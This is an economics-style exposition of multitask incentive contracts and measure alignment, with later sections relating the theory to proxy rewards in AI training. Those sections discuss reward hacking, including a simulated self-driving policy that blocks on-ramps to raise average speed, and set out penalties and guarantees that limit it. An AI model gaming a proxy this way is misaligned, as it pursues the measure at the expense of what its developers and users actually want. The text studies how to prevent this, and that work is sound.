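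A principal has to see how value changes with the agent's actions to learn about alignment, and the simplest way to change those actions is to change the piece rate. Agents paid a rate of b work until the effort of producing one more unit of the measure is no longer worth b to them. If the agent is risk-neutral, raising the rate is therefore worthwhile as long as each extra unit of the measure adds more than b in value. In the vector model, each extra unit adds f·g/|g|² in value, which is also the best rate. This trial is difficult to run because someone must measure true value for as long as it lasts.

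### Riskier jobs often have stronger incentives

The classic formula predicts weaker incentives in riskier jobs. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. Of eleven studies of executives, three found a significant negative relationship between risk and incentives, three found a significant positive one, and five found neither. Most measured risk by how much the company's returns varied. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, found that farmers kept a larger share where yields or profits were more variable. Companies were also more likely to franchise their outlets in riskier settings. Franchisees have much stronger incentives than managers of company-owned outlets because their income depends heavily on the outlet's results.

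Prendergast explains this with a construction company that has projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do, checks that it gets done and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties pay to the project's profit. Uncertainty leads the company to delegate, which in turn leads it to pay for results. A study that compares risk with incentives without observing employees' discretion will miss this and may find a positive relationship between risk and incentives.

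In Baker's model, the principal also gains more from paying for results when circumstances vary more. Suppose the principal can either set the agent's effort without knowing the state, or pay for results and let the agent, who knows the state, choose. In units where the marginal product of effort, V, averages 1, fixed instructions produce a surplus of ½. Paying on a perfect measure of value produces ½(1 + σV²), where σV is the standard deviation of V. This surplus is 0.63 if σV is ½, and 1 if σV is 1.

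This depends on having a good measure. If P varies as much as V but the two are uncorrelated, paying for results produces only 0.40 when both standard deviations are ½ and 0.25 when they are 1. The principal would do better to give instructions, and the advantage of doing so grows with uncertainty. Similarly, Prendergast points out that if unfamiliar accounting rules make it easier for the manager in Armenia to doctor the books, the negative relationship between risk and incentives can return. Prendergast therefore expects a positive relationship only where output is easy to measure well, as in sharecropping and franchising.

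These studies are a weak test of the noise factor, because the variance of returns combines luck with changes that a manager can see and respond to. They do not test the cosine, because none of them measures how the agent's actions affect value. The classic prediction does better in laboratory experiments, where experimenters can control the noise directly. In a simulated workplace, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019, *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*) found that principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when output was a noisier sign of effort.

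### Bonuses at car dealerships

Gibbs and colleagues tried to measure noise, distortion and manipulation separately. They surveyed the owners and managers of 1,203 American car dealerships and heard from at least one person at 326. Most managers earned at least one bonus calculated by formula, nearly always from gross or net profit. A manager's largest formula bonus was typically bigger than their salary. The managers rated the measure behind each bonus from 1 to 5 on five questions, such as how far it reflected factors outside their control and how far it encouraged them to manipulate it.

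The table gives the estimated difference in the bonus when a manager rated the measure one point better. The estimates adjust for differences such as experience and the number of people the manager supervised. For comparison, the largest formula bonus averaged about $131,000 among the general managers who received one, and between $37,000 and $54,000 among department managers.

| One point better on | Difference in bonus |
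|---|---|
| Freedom from factors outside the manager's control | +$8,151 |
| Reflecting the manager's overall performance | +$12,612 |
| Avoiding a short-term focus | −$4,600 (not significant) |
| Encouraging cooperation with other departments | +$11,257 |
| Giving little reason to manipulate it | +$8,795 |

The first row supports the prediction about noise, which most earlier studies had failed to confirm. Gibbs and colleagues are cautious about treating the second row as evidence about controllable risk, because they wrote the survey before that theory was in circulation. The survey question also comes close to measuring alignment. The cooperation and manipulation results fit the theory too, since dealers tie less money to measures that misdirect effort.

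The short-term result does not fit the prediction that distorted measures carry weaker incentives. Among department managers alone, bonuses were $4,836 larger for each point by which a measure encouraged a short-term focus, and this estimate is nearly three times its standard error. Gibbs and colleagues speculate that dealers may want quick sales, perhaps because of their terms with manufacturers. If so, a short-term measure would not be distorted in this industry.

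Dealers who emphasized customer service more paid smaller formula bonuses. None of the formulas included customer satisfaction, so the smaller bonuses look like a response to poor alignment. However, as the teacher example showed, leaving something out of a measure is not enough by itself to justify a lower rate. If poor alignment is the reason, then either extra sales are worth less to these dealers or service and sales compete for the manager's time.

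The researchers used survey data on the size of each bonus rather than the commission rate b, because rates on different measures are hard to compare. The vector model gives some support to this choice, since a risk-neutral agent's average bonus at the best rate is |f|²cos²θ, which depends on the measure's alignment but not its scale. The average bonus also depends on |f|, so more productive managers earn larger bonuses whatever the measure, and the study can control for this only roughly. A more serious problem is that managers who have just received a large bonus may rate the measure that produced it more highly. The survey shows that bonuses and ratings are correlated in the way the theory predicts, but not that the dealers chose the bonuses because of the measures' properties.

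Gibbs and colleagues also found that missing targets did more damage to a manager's prospects, such as pay rises and promotion, when the measure was easy to manipulate. Owners who cannot prevent manipulation through the contract may be trying to deter it afterwards. Some dealers also paid a second or third bonus based on another measure. These bonuses tended to be larger when the additional measure was better than the first at encouraging cooperation, or harder to manipulate.

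### Paying factory workers for quantity

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, changed workers' incentives in an experiment. Between 2009 and 2012, they studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it for quality, and did not record who had made the items they inspected. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check everything and trace each defect to a worker. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

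After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. Output per hour rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with the encouraging letter alone, so the money itself added about 16 percentage points. The average defect rate also rose, from 0.9% in the baseline period to 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

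Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the encouraging letter. This figure needs some caution because workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logarithms. They report that the results are robust to the size of that number. The simple average defect rate was also higher with the bonus (1.6%) than with the letter (1.2%), but the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

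The effect also depended on how the factory already paid its workers. Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97% among workers on a flat hourly wage. Workers already on piece rates increased their output by only 3.7%, and their defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already producing about as much as they could. The journal version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018) also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages.

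The experiment supports the agent's half of the theory, in which effort moves towards whatever the measure rewards. It provides less evidence about the principal's half, because the researchers chose the bonus without looking for the most profitable one. They report that output still rose after subtracting defects. If a defect costs the factory no more than the item itself, the extra output added value, and some pay for quantity may have been worthwhile. If faulty alarms drive customers away, the extra output could have reduced value. The simple vector model does not explain the fall in quality, because in that model paying more for one task does not change effort on the others. Explaining the fall requires assuming that workers take some care without being paid for it, and that they find care harder to keep up when they work faster.

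Whether workers neglect quality depends on whether they expect anyone to notice. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not detectably harm quality on jobs where managers could observe it. Edward Lazear found that output rose when a company that installed car windshields switched from salaries to piece rates. Those workers had to replace any faulty windshield at their own cost, so in effect the company paid only for sound ones.

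Workers may infer from a piece rate that someone is checking their work. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired temporary workers for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents for each envelope. The piece-rate workers produced about as much as the others, and their work was better, the reverse of the result in China. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that only an employer who can count output easily will choose a piece rate, and that workers expect such an employer to be good at catching mistakes too. If so, the workers believed the contract rewarded care as well as speed, which made it better aligned than its written terms suggest. This explanation is less likely to apply to permanent employees, such as the factory workers in Fujian, who know from experience how rarely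 anyone inspects their work.

A recent field experiment is closer to Baker's model, in which the agent can see where the measure is easiest to raise. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) examines six weeks of live-chat customer service at a Fortune Global 100 company. Firms often offer the same incentive for a whole category of tasks, although the reward is much easier to earn on some than on others. The experiment tests whether workers respond to how attainable the reward seems on each task rather than to the company's categories. They can do so only if they can tell the easier tasks from the harder ones before deciding how hard to work. The differences between tasks would then distort effort, though a manager who sees only the category's average results might mistake those differences for noise.

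## Effort costs, competing tasks and additional measures

Besides risk neutrality, the formula b* = (|f|/|g|) cos θ assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that doing more of one doesn't make the others harder, that the agent can in effect pay for the job by accepting a low or even negative salary, and that the principal has only one measure. If any of these assumptions fails, the best rate can change a great deal even if the angle between f and g stays the same.

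### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose that effort on two tasks costs ½c₁a₁² + ½c₂a₂², where a higher c means that a task gets harder more quickly. An agent on rate b does more of each task until another unit costs as much as it earns, so a₁ = bg₁/c₁ and a₂ = bg₂/c₂. Maximising value less the cost of effort, as before, gives

b* = (f₁g₁/c₁ + f₂g₂/c₂) / (g₁²/c₁ + g₂²/c₂)

Each task now has a weight of 1/c, because agents respond to pay mainly by doing more of what they find easy.

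The Sears mechanic's measure counts needed and needless repairs alike, and the best rate is ½ when both are equally hard. If needless repairs are four times as hard as needed ones (c₂ = 4), perhaps because customers are suspicious, the best rate rises to 0.8 and the contract achieves 80% of the first-best surplus. If they are a quarter as hard (c₂ = ¼), the best rate falls to 0.2 and the contract achieves 20%. The ordinary angle between f and g is 45 degrees in both cases.

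The angle becomes informative again if we divide each marginal product by the square root of its task's c before measuring the angle. In these cost-weighted units, the angle is 27 degrees when needless repairs are hard and 63 degrees when they are easy. Its squared cosine is again the share of the first-best surplus that the contract achieves.

Tasks can also affect each other's costs. Economists then write the cost of effort as ½a′Ca, where C is a table of numbers. Those on its diagonal are the c's above. The others show how far doing more of one task makes another harder (if positive) or easier (if negative). The best rate becomes

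b* = f′C⁻¹g / g′C⁻¹g

where C⁻¹, the inverse of C, does the work of the 1/c weights. Thiele derives the same rate with an extra term for risk in the denominator, and concludes that two people who do the same job under the same measure may need different contracts. The ideal mix of work also differs between them, because the first-best includes more of whatever a person finds easy. A perfectly aligned measure leads either of them to the right mix, since an agent paid in proportion to value weighs the costs just as the principal would. (In reward modelling, the base policy has a similar role to C, since it makes some answers cheaper to reach than others.)

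### Why the best measure may favour easy tasks

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, proves that a principal should always prefer an aligned measure to an equally precise distorted one when tasks are equally costly, but shows that this fails when costs differ and the agent dislikes risk. The published version, *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008), concludes that the best measure tilts towards the tasks that the agent finds easy.

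Among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ², the best one has marginal products proportional to f₁/(1 + λc₁) and f₂/(1 + λc₂), where λ is risk aversion divided by that ratio. It therefore responds less to a hard task than the task's value alone would justify.

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), but one is four times as hard as the other, so c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1. If |g|² and risk aversion × σ² are both 2, then λ is 1, and the best measure responds 0.4 times as strongly to the hard task as to the easy one. It produces a surplus of 0.275, compared with 0.240 for the perfectly aligned measure. The table splits the result into alignment and noise, both in cost-weighted units.

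| | Aligned measure | Tilted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Noise fraction | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Share of first-best surplus (the product) | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The tilted measure is slightly distorted but less affected by noise. A given rate exposes the agent to the same risk under either measure, but the agent does more work when the measure emphasises the easy task. If the valuable task is hard enough and the noise great enough, the best measure can be almost at right angles to value.

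The tilt disappears if the agent is risk-neutral, because λ is then zero and the best measure is proportional to f. The tilt also depends on comparing measures of equal length |g| for a given amount of noise. That comparison treats sensitivity to a hard task as equally good protection against noise as sensitivity to an easy one, although the agent hardly responds to incentives on the hard task. Schnedler proves that an aligned measure is again best if we instead compare measures with the same cost-adjusted ratio, g′C⁻¹g/σ². Rescaling effort so that all costs are equal does not avoid the problem, because it also changes the unadjusted ratio of length to noise.

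Budde replied to an early version of this objection by adjusting both congruity (as accountants call alignment) and risk for the agent's costs. In his example, only one of two tasks has value, but doing either makes the other easier. One measure records only the valuable task. The other records both tasks and has twice the noise variance, so the two measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio before any adjustment for costs.

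The measure that counts both tasks has an ordinary squared cosine of ½, but a cost-adjusted one of ¾. Even the first-best plan includes one unit of the worthless task for every two of the valuable one, so rewarding both equally is less harmful than the ordinary figure suggests. The measure's cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio is one and a half times that of the aligned measure, and the principal should prefer it once risk aversion exceeds 2. Budde interprets the ¾ as the squared cosine of the angle between the ideal and the actual efforts, but this is true only in cost-weighted units. In ordinary units, the squared cosine of that angle is 0.9.

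Budde also shows that redefining the tasks can restore the ordinary cosine, but one of the redefined tasks in the example is a multiple of a₂ − a₁, which does not correspond to any actual piece of work. The cost-weighted index is easier to interpret, but it requires the principal to know the agent's costs. Schnedler points out that a manager who knows these costs has an incentive to misstate them. So Schnedler's objection does not overturn the cosine rule for risk-neutral agents, but it does mean that judging a measure requires some knowledge of the agent's costs.

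### Tasks that compete for attention

The teacher in the earlier example received the full rate of 1 for test results. This assumed that preparing pupils for tests left just as much energy for creative teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine what happens when it does not. Suppose that teachers do some creative teaching without being paid for it, and that each extra unit of test preparation displaces k units of it. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and there is no noise, the extra unit adds only 1 − k to value, so the best rate is

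b* = 1 − k

This is the cost-weighted formula for a measure of one task. The best rate for test results falls from 1 to ½ if k is ½, and to zero if test preparation displaces creative teaching one for one. If the two tasks support each other and k is −½, the best rate rises to 1.5.

Competition between tasks is strongest when the total time is fixed. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Value is the product of the hours spent on each, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

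| Hours on the measured task | Hours on the other task | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A salaried worker who likes both tasks equally is willing to split the time as the employer asks. If the employer pays anything for the measured task, the worker will spend all ten hours on it and produce nothing of value. A conscientious worker might stop at seven or nine hours, but that would still be worse than an even split. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, however accurate the measure is.

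The ordinary angle does not show this. At five hours each, one more hour on either task would add 5 to value, so f = (5, 5), while g = (1, 0), and the angle is 45 degrees. But the worker can only move hours between the tasks. Moving a few minutes gains and loses value at the same rate, 5 an hour, so the alignment is zero if we consider only the changes the worker can make. Larger shifts reduce value by the square of the hours moved: moving one hour loses 1, two hours 4 and four hours 16.

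Incentive pay can still be worthwhile if it also leads the worker to work longer hours. Twelve hours split into nine and three would produce 27, although the employer would have to pay the worker for the extra time. Incentive pay can also help if the worker prefers the unmeasured task. Someone who would spend three hours on the measured task and seven on the other produces 21, and a little pay for the measured task could raise this towards 25.

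Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home remodelling. Builders often finish late, which greatly inconveniences the owners, yet few contracts reward them for finishing on time. Courtesy and attention to detail also matter, and a homeowner can't easily measure them. If the work is worthless without them, and the builder has no preference about how to divide time between tasks, the best contract contains no incentive, even if the builder is risk-neutral. Contracts for commercial buildings do commonly reward punctuality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the buyers can specify and monitor quality.

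This result holds only if builders do a reasonable amount of work without any incentive and time on one task is a perfect substitute for time on the other. Few jobs are likely to meet both conditions. When the factory workers in Fujian received a bonus for quantity, their average defect rate rose only to 1.6%, so most of them did not abandon quality. Partial competition between tasks lowers the best rate, but not necessarily to zero.

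### Workers who cannot pay for the job

In the simplest job, the employer set a rate of 1 and recovered the surplus by charging the worker a fee, which many workers could not afford. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) models a risk-neutral worker who can never pay the employer. The worker earns a bonus if a signal of performance is favourable, and effort makes this more likely.

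Treating the bonus as b, the worker's effort is bg as usual, and the average bonus payment is b²|g|². This is twice the cost of the effort. An employer who could charge a fee would get the difference back, but here the worker keeps it. The employer therefore maximises b f·g − b²|g|², which gives

b = ½ (|f|/|g|) cos θ

The bonus is half the usual best rate. It is still proportional to the cosine, so worse alignment means weaker incentives, but a low rate may now reflect the worker's lack of money rather than a poor measure. The employer receives half of the surplus that the measure could deliver, the worker receives a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost because the incentive is too weak.

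All this assumes that the worker's next best option is worth zero. An employer who has to offer more to attract the worker should raise the bonus, up to the usual best rate, before adding a salary.

Workers gain from better alignment in this model because the employer responds to a better measure with a larger bonus. The employer collects only two-thirds of the extra surplus, and so has less reason to pay for a better measure than the two parties would have together. Thiele finds that employers should spend more on measurement when the free measure is poorly aligned. They might buy a machine that checks the quality of finished goods or hire a supervisor to inspect them. A supervisor also needs an incentive to be diligent. Thiele finds that hiring one tends to be worthwhile when the free measure is poor and the employer can measure the supervisor's own work precisely enough.

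### Measures that correct each other

A second measure can restore strong incentives even if it is worse than the first. Suppose Sears also counts the parts that a mechanic uses, and that a needed repair takes one part but a needless one takes two. The number of repairs is a₁ + a₂ and the number of parts is a₁ + 2a₂. On its own, the number of parts is the worse measure, because its angle to value is 63 degrees and the angle for repairs is 45. But if Sears pays 2 for each repair and deducts 1 for each part, the mechanic earns 2 − 1 = 1 from a needed repair and 2 − 2 = 0 from a needless one. This removes the distortion and achieves the first-best, with the rate per repair rising from ½ to 2.

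With one measure, every effort the principal can induce lies on a line. With two measures that point in different directions, these efforts lie on a plane, and the principal should choose the point on it nearest to the first-best. The best weights are the coefficients from a regression of f on the marginal products of the measures. Budde takes this result from a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie. Thiele shows that the principal can always induce the ideal mix of work if there are as many measures as tasks and no measure is a combination of the others.

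Few firms measure every task, but they may not need to. Budde examines the balanced scorecard, Robert Kaplan and David Norton's system for combining financial results with measures such as customer satisfaction. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or true value. A balanced set with no redundant measures can achieve the first-best with a risk-neutral agent, even if there are fewer measures than tasks.

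Kaplan and Norton worried that a fixed formula might pay managers well for doing well on only a few objectives. Budde replies that with the right weights this could still happen by luck, but managers could not gain from neglecting the other objectives. If even one of the measures could not be verified in court, however, perhaps because it comes from a customer survey, a contract based on the rest would fall short of the first-best. In the repairs example, without the count of parts, the rate per repair would fall back to ½.

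Deducting for parts cancels the reward for needless repairs, but it also adds the random variation in parts to the mechanic's pay. If the two measures' noise terms are independent and risk aversion × σ² is 0.1 for each, the best contract pays 1.23 per repair and deducts 0.53 per part. This gives a surplus of 0.35, compared with 0.24 from paying for repairs alone. If risk aversion × σ² is 1 for each, the best weight on parts is exactly zero and the mechanic receives ⅓ per repair. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, analyse this trade-off between risk and the alignment of the overall measure. They find that the best weight on a measure does not necessarily rise when the measure becomes more sensitive to the agent's work, even if it is perfectly aligned with value.

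### Changing the job

When no further measure is available, an employer can still change which tasks compete with the measured one for a worker's time. In the ten-hour example, the employer could hire two people for five hours each and give each person one task. Then pay for the measured task could not draw time away from the other task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an employer can divide many small tasks freely between two identical workers, it should never make both responsible for the same task. If the two are to work different amounts, one should receive strong incentives and do all the tasks that are easy to measure, and the other should do the rest. For example, schools could use different teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. Many jobs are harder to divide. It would be difficult, for instance, to have one factory worker make an item and another be responsible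 for its quality.

Ownership can also balance incentives. Someone who owns a business has a reason to look after its long-term value, so strong pay for current sales is less likely to make them neglect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains why fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive. They also cite research finding that electronics firms tended to use employees rather than independent sales agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

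An employer can also forbid competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for restricting personal business at work is strongest when pay for performance is weak, because an official on a fixed salary, unlike a salesperson on commission, loses no income by making private calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a response to work that is hard to measure.

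### Hiring for the badly measured goal

Some decisions cannot be divided between two people, such as how to split a company's budget between profit and social or environmental impact. Chaigneau and colleagues explain why it can then help to hire a manager who cares more about impact, which is badly measured, than the owners do. Tying pay strongly to profit encourages the manager to use private knowledge about profitable opportunities, but also draws money away from impact. Paying more for measured impact would encourage the manager to improve the measure rather than the impact itself.

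Let α be the share of the budget that the manager would give to impact without any incentive, b₁ and b₂ the rates on impact and profit, and c the manager's cost of departing from α. The average share that goes to impact is then

α − (b₂ − b₁)/c

Suppose the owners would like this share to be 50%. In the earlier example from *Misaligned Agents*, where c is 1, a manager who shares their preferences will give impact only 37% of the budget on average. The ideal manager would choose 70% without incentives. That manager's rates are further apart (0.35 on profit and 0.15 on impact), which brings the average share back to exactly 50%. Because the manager's preference for impact offsets the contract's incentive to favor profit, the owners can reward profit more strongly without leaving impact underfunded.

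Whether the owners should hire a biased manager depends on each goal's value of ρσV/σP, the regression slope that set the best payment for a measure when the principal could also pay for effort. If the slopes for the two goals are equal, the owners should hire someone who shares their preferences, even if both measures are bad. Otherwise they should hire a manager who favours the goal with the lower slope.

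The benefit may be modest. In the example, the profit measure is far better than the impact measure, yet the biased manager raises the gain from using private information by only about 9%, from 0.152 to 0.165. The basic model also assumes that the owners can see what each candidate cares about. In practice, candidates might donate to charity or volunteer partly to influence how boards see them, a possibility that Chaigneau and colleagues examine in an extension.

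According to the theory, companies that proclaim a social purpose but pay their executives mainly for the stock price may be relying on the executives' own convictions to protect that purpose. But a company that did not care about its stated purpose might well choose the same pay scheme, so it is impossible to tell from the scheme alone whether a company cares. The theory also predicts that boards will hire less biased managers if social impact is better reported, because they could then pay for impact directly.

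## What the correlation between proxy and gold reward means

Researchers who train AI systems often describe a proxy reward by its correlation with the gold reward. Gibbons warned against judging a measure by its correlation with true value, but in the example of earnings and stock prices, only chance moved the two figures. A language model's different answers to the same prompt are different actions, so a correlation across them describes how the two rewards vary with the policy's actions.

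### The r-correlated proxy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to capture what they want over a familiar range of behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this observation into a definition. Let a base policy act, and score everything it does with both rewards. The proxy is r-correlated if the two scores have a correlation of r, and r is above zero. With S for the proxy reward, R for the gold reward and E for the average over the base policy's behaviour,

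r = E[(S − E[S])(R − E[R])] / (σproxy σR)

where σproxy and σR are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same behaviour.

In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. The gold reward is higher when everyone's total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the correlation r is positive. But a policy that maximises average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars stuck on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour had almost no influence on r.

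For Laidlaw and colleagues, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy. Earlier definitions set stricter conditions on the proxy. One counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the gold reward up to scaling, and another required the two rewards to stay within a fixed distance of each other everywhere. An r-correlated proxy, by contrast, can be wrong by any amount about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

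### Reward as a marginal product

A policy that gives answer x with probability P(x) earns an average gold reward of

Σ P(x) R(x)

Raising the probability of answer x adds R(x) to this average per unit of probability. R(x) is therefore the marginal product of giving answer x more often, and S(x) is the marginal effect of the same action on the proxy. Each possible answer is a task in the economists' sense.

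In longer activities such as driving, the occupancy measure replaces P(x). It is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments usually counting for less. Average reward is again the sum of each share times its reward.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy can give one answer more often only by giving others less often, like the worker who divides ten hours between two tasks. Only the differences between rewards therefore matter, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the correlation either.

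To find the best incentive strength, we need a cost of moving probability. Let Q(x) be the base policy's probability for answer x, and let a(x) = P(x)/Q(x) − 1 be the proportional change, so that a is 0.5 for an answer that becomes 50% more common. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of a² over the base policy:

χ² = Σ Q(x) a(x)² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

Suppose that moving probability costs (κ/2)χ², where κ is a positive number. This has the same form as the ½a² that effort cost a worker. If a developer multiplies the proxy by b, the policy with the highest reward after this cost has

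a(x) = (b/κ)(S(x) − E[S])

It makes an answer more common in proportion to how far the answer's proxy reward exceeds the average. The average gold reward rises by (b/κ)rσRσproxy and the cost is b²σ²proxy/(2κ). The difference between them is greatest at

b* = rσR / σproxy

How strongly the policy responds to the proxy is then b*/κ = rσR/(κσproxy).

This is Baker's rate ρσV/σP for a principal who can also pay for effort, with the possible answers in place of the states of the world and the fixed total of probability in place of the separate payment for effort. The correlation is the right statistic in both cases, and training on the proxy achieves a share r² of the surplus that training on the gold reward could achieve.

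Suppose that a prompt has four possible answers, which the base policy gives equally often, and that κ is 2.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| C | −1 | 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| D | −1 | −2 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

The standard deviation is 1 for the proxy and about 1.41 for the gold reward, and r is 0.71, so b* is 1. Training on the proxy raises the average gold reward by 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. Training on the gold reward raises it by 1 at a cost of 0.5, which leaves twice the surplus. Training on the proxy wastes effort because it promotes B along with A.

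### The base policy as a cost of effort

Changing the probability of answer x by δ incurs a penalty of (κ/2)δ²/Q(x). The answer's c, which measured how quickly a task got harder, is therefore κ/Q(x). The same change in probability is penalized 50 times as heavily for an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time as for one that it gives half the time.

In these cost-weighted units, and with constants removed, r is the cosine of the angle between the gold and proxy rewards. This is the proxy's alignment, cos θ, for the changes a policy can make. The angle in the example is 45 degrees, the same as for the mechanic and the teacher. Because the weights come from the base policy, the correlation between the same two rewards can be high under one base policy and low under another.

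A developer can learn about alignment before any optimisation begins, by drawing a range of answers from the base policy and asking people to judge them. This gives developers an advantage over employers, who can learn about alignment only by changing what their workers do.

However, the developer should measure the correlation among answers to the same prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition pools all situations, including differences that the policy cannot affect. Suppose that some prompts are easy and get good answers from almost any model, which adds a common component with a variance of 9 to both rewards, and that the differences between answers to a given prompt have a variance of 1 in each reward and are unrelated. The pooled correlation is 0.9, as it was for earnings and the stock price in the business-cycle example, but choosing answers by the proxy would not raise the average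 gold reward. Most reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so differences in their scores between prompts are partly an accident of training.

The pooled correlation can also understate how well the proxy guides decisions. In one of their proofs, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where the proxy and gold rewards agree perfectly wherever the policy has a choice and disagree only where it has none. The correlation can then be arbitrarily close to zero, even though the proxy is a perfect guide to every decision.

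### Penalties and pay rates

Maximising b times the proxy minus (κ/2)χ² gives the same policy as maximising the proxy minus (κ/2b)χ², so multiplying the reward by b is the same as dividing the penalty coefficient by b. This also holds for the KL penalty that developers normally use, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. An employer takes workers' effort costs as given and chooses the rate, while developers usually leave the reward alone and choose the coefficient. In both cases, only the ratio of the incentive to the cost or penalty matters.

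A mechanic's effort is a real burden that the employer has to pay for, but moving a language model's probability from one answer to another does not in itself make anyone worse off. So a developer who could train directly on the gold reward would need no penalty and would make the model give answer A every time, for an average gold reward of 2.

The formula for b* thus maximises gold reward minus a penalty that doesn't represent any loss to the developer. The average gold reward itself keeps rising in proportion to b/κ until some answer's probability reaches zero. The usual reason for the penalty is that rare answers might be much worse than the proxy suggests, and the correlation is weak evidence about them because it mostly reflects answers the base policy gives fairly often. The formula doesn't determine how large κ should be to guard against this, but a developer could choose κ by working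 out how bad the outcome could be for a given r.

### A guarantee from the correlation alone

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in gold reward. Let m be the rise in the average proxy reward over the base policy, in units of σproxy. Then

gain in gold reward / σR ≥ (1/r)[m − √(1 − r²) √χ²]

To make this guarantee as large as possible, a developer should maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σproxy √(1 − r²)

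The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect. It is 0.6σproxy when r is 0.8 and 0.92σproxy when r is 0.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a given χ², a worse proxy lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain, despite the 1/r in front of the bracket. The guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this factor falls from 0.5 when r is 0.8 to about 0.21 when r is 0.4.

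The guarantee applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Otherwise r contains no information about the new behaviour, and χ² is infinite. Making rare behaviour common also makes χ² large. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave 1 time in 100, χ² is 99. With r at 0.8, that answer would need a proxy reward about six standard deviations above average for the guarantee to be positive.

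The KL divergence of the same policy is only 4.6 nats, because KL uses the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue that χ² is the better penalty. They also recommend measuring divergence between occupancy measures (how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there) rather than between the probabilities of individual actions. The two are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but over many steps small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences that includes KL, no penalty based on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

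The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues may also fail to identify a better policy. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. The rule still prevents reward hacking there, because the developer can always stay with the base policy.

### The tightest guarantee, and why it holds

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every gold reward that has correlation r with the proxy and find the one that makes a given policy look worst. This gives a larger guarantee:

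gain in gold reward / σR ≥ r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

The proof splits the gold reward into a part along the proxy and a part at right angles to it. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The gold reward is then

R = rS + √(1 − r²) U

Here rS is the regression of the gold reward on the proxy, and U is the residual, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. U is uncorrelated with S.

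We can split the policy's change in the same way, into a = mS + w, where w is uncorrelated with S. Since the average of a² is χ² and the average of (mS)² is m², the average of w² is χ² − m².

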